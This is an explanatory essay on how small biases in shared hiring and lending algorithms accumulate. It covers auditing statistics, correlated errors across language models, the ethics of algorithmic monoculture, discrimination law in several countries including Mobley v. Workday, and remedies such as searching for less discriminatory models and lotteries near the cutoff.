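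### When every gap is significant

With millions of records, the problem reverses. The usual test, which Bommasani and colleagues applied to each pymetrics position, divides the gap by the typical size of a chance difference:

z = (gap in selection rates) ÷ √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the selection rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. A result above 1.96 counts as significant. For the lender with ten million applicants from each group, z is 45. But a gap of a twentieth of a percentage point, 50% against 49.95%, also passes, with a z of 2.2 and an impact ratio of 0.999.

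At that scale, errors in the records matter more than chance. If the lender lost the group label on one in every 500 approved applications from B, equal approval rates would turn into this same "significant" gap. The test can't detect that kind of error, and race was missing for about 60% of pymetrics applicants.

Hickey and colleagues, writing about very large medical registries, advise researchers to ask whether an effect is big enough to matter to patients, regardless of statistical significance. An auditor has to ask whether an effect is big enough to matter to applicants, and should look at the ratio, the gap in percentage points and the number of people affected, because any one of them can look small when another is large.

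### What to count together

The auditor also has to choose a unit. In this invented market, two firms each recruit clerks and drivers.

| Applications counted | A recommended | B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks, firm 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 for B |
| Clerks, firm 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for A |
| Drivers, firm 1 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for A |
| Drivers, firm 2 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 for B |
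| All jobs at firm 1 | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |
| All clerk jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |
| Whole market | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 1.00 |

All four positions fall below the four-fifths threshold, and all four gaps are statistically significant. Combining the positions by firm, by occupation or across the market makes the gaps disappear.

The pooled figures correctly show that a would-be clerk from B who can apply to both firms has the same overall prospects as one from A. But that doesn't help someone who can only get to firm 1. The auditor should compare selection rates for the position to find out whether firm 1 screens clerks fairly, and across the market to find out whether B ends up worse off, counting only jobs that people could realistically take. A single decision has no selection rate, so testing for bias at that level requires paired applications.

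An audit can follow official rules and still miss discrimination in individual positions. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to combine this data across employers and positions. An audit done that way would give the market above a perfect score, and would have missed the 82 positions in the pymetrics records that showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

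Splitting the data leaves fewer people in each slice, which makes gaps harder to detect. The MRC CBU table gives 99 people per group as the number needed to detect a difference between 60% and 40%, so the invented positions only just have enough applicants, even with gaps of 20 points.

An auditor can better detect a small bias that recurs in every position by measuring the gap within each position and then averaging the gaps. With 1,000 positions the size of the average pymetrics one, this method could detect a consistent gap of about half a point, which would be too small to detect in any single position. Gaps in opposite directions still cancel in the average, so the auditor should also report how widely the gaps vary.

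### Do the deciders agree too often?

If many organisations share a bias, their decisions should match more often than unrelated decisions would. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

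On HELM, a public leaderboard with 71 models, each question has three wrong answers, so two models that both miss a question would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time if they picked among those at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

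They also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the combinations by hand. Treating the hand ratings as correct, they found that the errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none.

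The 0.3% baseline is very easy to exceed, because real employers don't choose at random. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom 20 careful recruiters would also have rejected.

Mistakes by the human rater could also inflate the correlation of 0.65. If the rater was too harsh on a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would seem too generous, and their "errors" would match. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) has the same problem. It reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If two people forecast the chance of heads in a series of coin tosses, and each says 50% give or take an independent slip of about ten points, both will be about 50 points too low whenever the coin lands heads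 and about 50 points too high whenever it lands tails. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.96, though they share no bias. Spiro compares the 0.77 with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on different questions.

### Hard questions and weak applicants

Even with a perfect answer key, unrelated models can fail together more often because some questions are harder than others, a limitation Kim and colleagues mention. Suppose two unrelated models each get 70% of questions right. If all the questions are equally hard, both models will fail on 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Each still scores 70%, but both now fail on 15% of the questions.

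Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards to allow for this. (Nikhil Garg co-wrote both papers.) They borrowed a model from educational testing:

chance of a correct response = Φ(a × θ + d)

θ is a model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong answer counts as a hard item. They then checked whether models still agreed more than these probabilities predicted. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

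The result also depended on which models Jo and colleagues compared. They trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and so tend to make similar mistakes. The forests seemed unrelated when analysed alone, but a correlation appeared among them when the researchers added other kinds of model. The same happened with OpenAI's models on HELM. If all the models in a comparison fail on the same questions, those failures look like the result of hard questions rather than of similarities between the models.

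A flexible enough baseline can account for any agreement between models. With two models, we can sort the questions into four groups: those both got right, those only the first got right, those only the second got right, and those both got wrong. Within each group, each model is either always right or always wrong, so no correlation remains. Jo and colleagues prove that this works for any number of models, with at most 2ᵐ groups for m models.

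They see evidence of some real monoculture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where models clustered by developer rather than by subject or overall accuracy. They could not tell whether there was any on HELM.

This matters for any independence baseline, including the one for pymetrics. In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation, compared with roughly 3% if the decisions had been independent. That baseline accounts for each position's rejection rate but not for differences between applicants. Suppose half of all applicants have a 67% chance of rejection at any position, the other half have a 17% chance, and each applicant's results are independent across positions. The overall rejection rate is still 42%, but 10% of people who apply to four positions get no recommendation. After ten applications, the same mix leaves only 0.9% without a recommendation,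 compared with the 4% observed, but few people applied that often and they were probably not typical.

The 10% figure shows that some people did badly everywhere, but not whether they suited fewer jobs or the games underrated them each time.

Adjusting for applicants' quality could easily hide the bias an auditor is looking for. If every model penalises the same proxy, members of B will fail more often everywhere. A baseline that estimates quality from the models' own decisions will treat them as weak applicants and show no excess agreement. The auditor needs evidence of quality from outside the system, such as later job performance. Jo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what the baseline may account for, then repeating the analysis with several reasonable baselines.

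### From scores to people

Even if all of this is done well, it may not show how a system affects people, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He writes that an algorithm's statistics have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, because the outcome depends on the organisation around the algorithm.

The best example comes from Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than Black defendants when the state introduced risk scores for bail decisions. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges had been. Within the same county, both groups saw similar increases in release.

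Suppose release rates rise by 10 percentage points in rural counties and by 2 in urban ones, and that three-quarters of white defendants but a quarter of Black defendants are in rural counties. Release rates then rise by 8 points for white defendants and 4 for Black defendants. Pooling the counties reveals the gap in this example, but neither an audit of the scores nor a comparison within each county would find its cause.

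Narayanan also objects that bias audits distract from whether a tool works. As far as Narayanan knows, no vendor of hiring software has ever allowed an independent audit of how well its scores predict job performance. Journalists who tested Retorio, a tool that analyses video interviews, found that the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A tool like that could still treat every group equally and pass a bias audit.

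The Kentucky objection is strongest where people have discretion. Judges could ignore the scores, and at the wholesale company described earlier, ratings were only weakly linked to promotion. The objection is much weaker where software rejects applicants automatically. Narayanan still accepts that a statistical disparity can be a useful warning sign.

Pymetrics may lie somewhere in between. To check, a researcher would need to know who got an interview after the recommendation, who got the job and how well they did it.

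With interview records, the researcher could compare applicants who scored just above 0.5 with those who scored just below it, since the two sets are nearly identical. If 30% of the first set and 5% of the second got interviews, the recommendation would have raised the chance of an interview by 25 percentage points. If the effect were the same for all other applicants, white applicants' 5.8-point lead in recommendations would give them a lead of about 1.5 points in interviews (0.058 × 0.25). If the two sets got interviews equally often, the gap in recommendations would have little effect on applicants near the cutoff.

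### Who holds the records?

No single organisation has all of this information. A vendor can follow one person across many employers but may not know who got a job. It may not know applicants' race either. At pymetrics, for example, clients decided whether the company could ask.

The US government collects annual figures on workforce make-up at companies with at least 100 employees. These EEO-1 reports are anonymous totals, so nobody can use them to follow one applicant from employer to employer. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies could use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, or at least watch for longer job searches in national surveys, though longer searches could have many causes. Counting vendors would not be enough either, since models from different companies can reject the same people.

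Language models are far easier to study. Leaderboards publish each model's answers to the same questions, so Kim and colleagues could compare hundreds of models without the developers' cooperation. They encourage leaderboards to track these correlations routinely.

Researchers depend on a company's goodwill to get records about real applicants. Pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues access only until 31 December 2025. They know of no workable way to get similar data from other vendors, and they worry that their findings will make companies less willing to share records or to ask applicants about race. They want legislators to consider making researchers' access compulsory, as the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 did for online platforms with at least 45 million EU users.

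## Does the result count as discrimination, in ethics and in law?

Suppose an auditor shows that the invented lender's address deduction causes 100,000 loan refusals in group B. The lender might reply that it did nothing wrong in any single case. Everyone refused because of the deduction was within two points of the pass mark, and lenders are allowed to refuse borderline applicants.

But the lender also made one decision, to adopt the rule, that affected every applicant from B. The people who wrote the deduction had time to check whether addresses predict repayment, so they lack the excuse of a tired loan officer who misjudges one file. A pattern can therefore be wrong even if each decision in it is defensible on its own.

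That reasoning works best when one organisation chose the rule and the losses fall on one social group. It is harder to apply when many organisations chose the rule separately, or when the people it rejects have nothing else in common.

### When an arbitrary rule spreads

For the harder case, Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, imagine a hiring model whose training data include a few graduates of Williams College, a small US college, who all happened to be terrible employees. The model learns to reject Williams graduates, which doesn't help the employer. Does the employer wrong a good applicant from Williams by rejecting them?

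Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision does not in itself wrong the applicant. They consider three meanings of "arbitrary". If it means unpredictable, applicants would like predictable employers but have no general right to them. If it means unconstrained by rules, it doesn't describe software, which follows rules. If it means unreasonable, the argument depends on whose reasons count. An employer may owe the public or the applicant a good reason, but then the wrong is failing in that duty, which an efficient rule could also do. If only the employer's own reasons count, the applicant must claim that the employer owes them a duty to do what is good for the employer, which Creel and Hellman find odd.

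They also consider the principle that like cases should be treated alike. People are alike only with respect to some purpose, such as making widgets. A tool that picks one of two equally good widget makers and rejects the other is bad at picking widget makers, so this is the same complaint as before.

There are exceptions. An employer who rejects people for their race wrongs them, but not because the decision is arbitrary. Race can be a statistically useful proxy. An employer who announces one set of criteria and uses another may be breaking a promise.

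The conclusion changes when the same rule spreads across a sector:

1. If many employers use the rule, the Williams graduate loses access to a large part of the job market instead of one job.
2. Exclusion on that scale is a serious harm on many moral theories, whether they emphasise freedom, people's capacities, social standing or the position of the worst off.
3. Anything that does such harm needs a justification.
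4. An arbitrary rule has none, because it doesn't even serve the employers who use it.

Arbitrariness therefore matters only indirectly, at the last step. Accuracy counts in a rule's favor, but Creel and Hellman think it may not be enough to justify widespread exclusion from an important good.

Creel and Hellman explain why the exclusion is bad better than they explain who did wrong. If the first employer to adopt the tool wronged nobody, it is hard to see how the hundredth did by adopting it for the same reason. They could reply that their complaint is about so many employers using the same tool, which a legislature could change but a single employer couldn't. That seems right, but it makes the wrong a failure of policy, more like a badly regulated monopoly than an insult.

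It also matters how complete the exclusion is. In the pymetrics simulation, the least successful person still got a recommendation from 52 of 495 models, so the first step was only partly met. A one-point bias in a lender's rule doesn't by itself shut anyone out of a sector.

### Did the rejected applicant have a chance?

In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel now bases the objection instead on contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject it. Creel argues that people whom a shared screening rule excludes everywhere could reasonably reject the rule if a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion without moving it to other people. This version of the objection doesn't require the rule to be arbitrary.

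Creel counts someone as having had a chance at a job only if their score guarantees that a human will consider them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs can no longer win the championship, but it had a chance when the season began. Likewise, an applicant had a chance while preparing the application or playing the screening games.

Their analogy fits a single employer better than it fits many. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for other employers, so the applicant had only one chance, like a team whose single season decided entry to every league's playoffs.

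Hedden and Raghavan also consider the objection that a shared rule prevents people from improving their prospects through effort. They reply that this assumes an unrealistic algorithm that looks only at fixed traits, and that separate rules mostly reward people who are able to send more applications. But pymetrics kept a set of results for 330 days, and during that time it was close to such an algorithm.

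Creel's objection might be stronger if it were about people's chances of getting the job itself. When the number of jobs is fixed, employers sharing a rule doesn't change how many people go without, but it might leave some of them with no chance from the start. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with unequal claims should have chances in proportion to their claims. Hedden and Raghavan doubt the second part, because fairness may just require giving the job to the best candidate. They also argue that even if Broome is right, certainty can be closer to his ideal than a lottery.

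Suppose two candidates ought to have a 90% and a 10% chance of being picked. A shared ranking that always picks the stronger candidate is off by 10 percentage points for each of them, while a coin toss is off by 40.

This works only if the ranking is right. A ranking that always picks the weaker candidate is off by 180 points. On this measure, a ranking has to be right in more than 62.5% of such pairs to beat the coin on average. Separate algorithms would normally do better than a coin, so a ranking would have to be right even more often to beat them. A rule that keeps underrating strong members of B gets those pairs wrong, so the reply is least convincing for the rules that cause the most concern.

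### Individuals or groups?

Creel and Hellman's argument, Creel's later version and the reply about chances all concern individuals, so they would apply equally if the people shut out were a random mixture. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel explicitly argues that the harms of monoculture can't be reduced to discrimination. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) also start from opportunity in *Algorithmic Pluralism*. They want to ease severe bottlenecks in algorithmic decision-making so that many different people have several routes to a good outcome.

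In arguments about groups, a rule can be unjust without shutting anyone out. A rule that deprives group B of one loan in a hundred may leave every applicant with a fair chance at another lender, yet still add to a disadvantage that B's members already have.

The law mostly follows the second kind of argument. A Williams graduate rejected by every employer in the country would have no claim under US discrimination law, because attending a particular college isn't a protected characteristic. If most Williams graduates belonged to one ethnic group, the same rejection might support a claim.

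### Does discrimination require intent?

Liu argues that accumulated bias would look very much like discrimination but that the law would be unlikely to recognise it, because it results from many small decisions, none of them intended to discriminate. A footnote supports this with US constitutional cases, including *Memphis v. Greene* (1981). Memphis had closed a street running through a white neighbourhood, and most of the drivers affected were Black. The Supreme Court upheld the closure, and the lack of proven discriminatory intent counted heavily against the residents who had sued.

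Those cases interpret the Constitution, but statutes on jobs and housing go further. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma or a passing score on general tests for its better jobs. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. The company hadn't shown that either requirement measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination, also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress added this doctrine, called disparate impact, to the statute in 1991.

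In a disparate-impact case, the applicants first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, in the University of Miami Law Review, sets out the other two steps. The employer can respond by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that meets the employer's needs and that the employer refused to adopt.

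*Jones v. City of Boston* shows how the steps work with a gap of one percentage point. From 1999 to 2006, Boston tested police officers' hair for drugs. About 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% of white ones. The impact ratio for passing was about 0.99, far above the four-fifths threshold, but Black officers failed more than four times as often. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that a statistically significant gap was enough for the first step, however small the gap was. In 2016 the court accepted that the test was job-related but sent the third step back to the trial court, because adding follow-up urine tests might have been as accurate while wrongly accusing fewer Black officers.

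Other US courts have wanted a gap to be large as well as statistically significant, so the same case might have ended at the first step there.

For the positions in the pymetrics records that showed adverse impact, the first step in a legal claim, showing that impact, would be the easiest. An employer would then need evidence that the scores predicted good work, not only that successful applicants played the games like current staff. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether a less discriminatory model was available, because they couldn't see how pymetrics had developed the ones it used. They also point out that adverse impact doesn't by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

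### Indirect discrimination in Europe and Britain

European Union directives and Britain's Equality Act 2010 don't require intent for indirect discrimination either. Under section 19 of the British act, a claimant must show that a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic, including the claimant, at a particular disadvantage. The rule is unlawful unless the organisation can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

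The ruling in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) applies particularly well to opaque software, although the case concerned an ordinary test. Civil servants had to pass a skills assessment before they could be promoted, and candidates from ethnic minorities passed at about 40% of the white candidates' rate, for reasons nobody knew. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test caused the disadvantage, but didn't have to explain why. By that reasoning, applicants rejected after playing online games wouldn't have to prove which game had caused the gap.

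The employer in such a case can still show that a particular claimant failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up. But when the bias is small, there may be no way to tell who lost out because of it, as with the one refused applicant in 51 in the lending example. US courts have sometimes dealt with a similar problem in job cases by dividing back pay among everyone who might have been hired. If a court did that with the loans, each refused applicant would get about 2% of what a loan was worth.

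European law can also treat a small gap as evidence of discrimination if it lasts. *Seymour-Smith* concerned a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. In 1999, the European Court of Justice doubted that these figures alone were enough to show discrimination, but added that a "lesser but persistent and relatively constant disparity over a long period" could also be evidence of it. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the House of Lords found that the gap had persisted for long enough, but ruled that the government had justified the rule.

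So a court can consider that a disadvantage has persisted over time, which is part of what makes it systemic. Because each claim still concerns a rule that a particular defendant applied, the court can't easily consider whether the disadvantage also persists across organisations.

### Canada's systemic discrimination

Canadian law uses the term "systemic discrimination". In 1981, women held 0.7% of the blue-collar jobs at the railway Canadian National in the St. Lawrence region. A human rights tribunal traced this to several of the company's practices, including a mechanical aptitude test that the jobs didn't require. It ordered the company to give women one in four new blue-collar jobs until they held 13% of all its blue-collar jobs in the region. When the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in 1987, Chief Justice Brian Dickson wrote that systemic discrimination results from "the simple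 operation of established procedures of recruitment, hiring and promotion", none of them necessarily designed to discriminate.

Canadian law comes closest to addressing small losses that multiply over several stages, because a tribunal can look at how the stages work together. Under US law, the applicant must normally identify each particular practice, although the Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets a court treat the whole process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts.

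Under US law, good overall results don't excuse bias at one stage of a selection process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the candidates who had failed the test could still sue, because Title VII protects individuals as well as groups. For the same reason, a vendor couldn't defend bias in filling one job by pointing to balanced results across all jobs.

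Liu is therefore wrong that the law generally does not cover unintended bias. Even under the treaty Liu cites, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a neutral rule can violate the equality clause through its effects, without intent. The UN committee that monitors the treaty accepted this in *Althammer v. Austria* (2003).

The claim about accumulation is stronger, because all these doctrines require a defendant, and none holds anyone responsible for the combined effect of 100 employers that each have a small gap of their own. Liu's own example, a fleet of self-driving cars, also fits the law poorly. Discrimination statutes typically cover areas such as jobs, housing and credit, and a carmaker provides none of these to a pedestrian.

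### One vendor, many employers

Applicants rejected by many employers that use the same software might be able to sue its vendor. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, is testing that idea. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday instead of the employers after he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and got none of them. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

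Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, and Workday was none of these to Mobley in the ordinary sense. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the court rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency in July 2024 but allowed the claim that it acted as the employers' agent. The court reasoned that employers had allegedly handed over a traditional part of hiring, in a passage quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. The software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others, which went beyond applying criteria the employers had set.

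The court also worried about a gap in liability. As Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains, if a vendor secretly built discrimination into its product, employers who didn't know wouldn't have intended to discriminate, so without the agency theory nobody would be liable. The EEOC supported the theory at the time.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed a similar gap in credit scoring in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if lenders rely heavily on it. Otherwise, an applicant would have no effective rights against either the bureau, which had the information, or the lender, which didn't. The ruling concerns explanations and human review rather than discrimination, but the problem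 arose in the same way, because one company produced the scores and others used them to make decisions.

The next question in *Mobley* is whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 the court preliminarily approved an opt-in collective action on age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have joined. The plaintiffs have also asked for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed those classes and asked the court to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A hearing on both requests is due on March 9, 2027.

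Workday argues that it made none of the decisions. It says that two different companies built the three features at issue, that each customer chooses whether to turn them on, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective.

In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart as a class, largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions about pay and promotion and nothing linked those decisions. A shared algorithm could provide that link. If Workday can show that its customers each set up the software differently, the case against it will look more like Walmart's. The degree of monoculture would then help decide whether the plaintiffs can sue as a class.

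Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so applicants' accounts of those results couldn't reveal a bias of a few points. This weakens Workday's argument that applicants described the same results from 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Only a comparison of rates could reveal such a bias, and Workday says the data handed over in the case don't include applicants' ages.

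Courts disagree about whether the disparate-impact part of the age discrimination statute protects job applicants as well as employees. Two federal appeals courts have held that it doesn't, according to HR Dive, while the California court hearing the case held in 2017 that it does. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June 2026 the court allowed claims under California law, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Workday denies that its software discriminated, and no court has yet decided the question.

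### The federal retreat in the United States

*Mobley* is a private lawsuit, and such lawsuits matter more now that the federal government has cut back its own disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give that enforcement low priority and to start removing the doctrine from their regulations. Later that year, the EEOC told staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

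Lending regulators moved in the same direction. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact in July 2025. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover disparate impact. Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under it.

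Rejected applicants can still sue, because neither an executive order nor the Justice Department's 2026 opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional can repeal a statute. The opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind courts. However, applicants lose the help of an agency that can demand a vendor's records before anyone knows whether there is a case. When a small bias is spread over many employers, that may matter more than losing the right to sue would, because no single applicant could discover the bias.

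States can still investigate. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that Earnest's underwriting model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. One input was the average default rate at the applicant's college. The case resembles the invented Williams example, but this input probably carried some real information, and the applicants whose scores it lowered shared a protected characteristic.

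### State and city laws on hiring software

Some states have passed laws specifically for AI, and they disagree about whether discrimination requires intent. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a proxy for one. A Texas law that took effect on the same day prohibits AI systems built with the intent to discriminate, and provides that a disparate impact isn't enough to prove that intent. A hiring model that unintentionally selects fewer applicants from a protected group could therefore violate the Illinois law but not the Texas one.

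California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025. They treat a vendor that carries out hiring functions for an employer as the employer's agent, much like the theory in *Mobley*. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that requires reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but postponed its start date in 2025. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, so an employer there couldn't answer a claim by saying that the software made the choice.

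New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor test it each year and to publish selection rates and impact ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although the figure might help someone sue under another law.

The city's rules let an employer rely on an audit that pools other employers' data if that employer has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer's software recommends 100 of 200 white applicants and 60 of 200 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.60. Other employers using the same vendor recommend 1,000 of 2,000 white applicants and 980 of 2,000 Black applicants. The first employer can publish the pooled ratio of 0.95.

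Compliance with the law is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers a tool, and many publish nothing. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. State auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

### The EU's AI Act

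The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on software providers whether or not a rejected applicant complains. It classifies software as high-risk if it filters job applications, evaluates candidates, targets job advertisements or assesses people's creditworthiness. Providers must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them. In some circumstances, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to do this, which helps with the problem of missing records that hampered the pymetrics study.

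The act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will shape later inputs. But these duties apply to each system separately. A provider doesn't have to find out whether the people its system rejects are also rejected by every other employer, so several compliant systems could still all reject the same applicants.

As passed, the act applied its high-risk rules from August 2, 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for hiring and credit systems to as late as December 2027. Employers and lenders should check the amended text for the current date. In the meantime, EU law on indirect discrimination applies to them whether or not they use software.

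## What reduces the effect, and what does it cost?

Discrimination laws mostly require employers and lenders to avoid unjustified gaps between groups, without saying how. The most direct remedy is to reduce the bias in the rule, which leaves less of it to grow at a cut-off or in a feedback loop. Other remedies leave the bias in place and are meant to stop it from building up or from affecting the same people every time.

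### Finding a fairer model that is just as accurate

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 50 in each group would repay. Both models below make 40 mistakes, so both are 80% accurate.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: good borrowers refused, bad ones approved | 5, 15 | 10, 10 |
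| Group B: good borrowers refused, bad ones approved | 15, 5 | 10, 10 |
| Approved from A and from B | 60 and 40 | 50 and 50 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 1.00 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer Model 2. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap almost always exists, and that companies should have to look for one. Developers already train many versions of a model with different inputs and settings, so measuring each version's group gap as well as its accuracy adds little work.

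Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, let an independent monitor look for less discriminatory versions of its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. It then tested every possible subset of the model's inputs, along with different training settings, and found several versions with smaller gaps and performance within the margin of uncertainty around the original's. Upstart replied that the change would reduce accuracy too much and declined to adopt the monitor's approach. The project took nearly two years, and the two sides never agreed on how close a replacement's accuracy has to be to the original's.

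A very accurate model leaves less room for improvement because it has few mistakes to redistribute. A gap that disappears in old records may also return with new applicants. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show how results on old data can mislead by describing a rule that approves only the people in that data who repaid, but approves every new applicant. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and produces no gap among new applicants, yet no lender could use it. They want courts to ask how an alternative would probably perform in future, and to be warier of complicated models. They also prove that finding a less discriminatory model can be computationally intractable in general, but argue that this is unlikely to matter much in practice. In their tests on real data, randomly generated alternatives sometimes narrowed the gap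 for new people without worsening performance.

This kind of repair reaches more people when many organisations share a rule. If 100 lenders use one model that deducts points for certain addresses, a single update fixes it for all their applicants. If each lender had its own model with the same deduction, someone would have to find it 100 times, and a small lender might have too few records to notice it. The advantage depends on somebody checking the shared model, and a bad repair would spread just as fast.

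### People whom every good model rejects

*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it helps to have many models to choose from. The study used data modelled on a real hospital's patients to simulate a care programme with 250 places for 1,000 people. About 320 of them qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses the next year. Each of four methods produced roughly 1,000 or more models with almost the same accuracy. Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of the qualified patients didn't get a place from any of its models.

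A racial gap also remained. Even in the fairest selection each method found, the Black patients chosen had 12% to 19% more chronic illnesses than the White patients chosen, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be selected. Jain and colleagues point out that other selections with just as many qualified patients would have removed this gap. But finding those selections requires knowing who will fall ill, which no hospital knows in advance, so the comparison overstates what a better search could do.

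More seriously, all the models gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. Choosing among models can't remove a bias they all learned from the same data.

### A lottery near the line

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) proposes giving some places outright to the top applicants and filling the rest by lottery among applicants close to the cutoff.

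Suppose several employers use the same ranking of 1,000 applicants, and each has 250 interviews to offer. An applicant's chance of being good at the job falls steadily from 90% at the top of the ranking to 10% at the bottom. Every employer would normally interview the top 250. If they use a lottery instead, each employer interviews the top 125 and randomly draws another 125 from the next 250 people, giving each of those 250 a 50% chance of an interview with that employer.

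| | Top 250 only | With a lottery |
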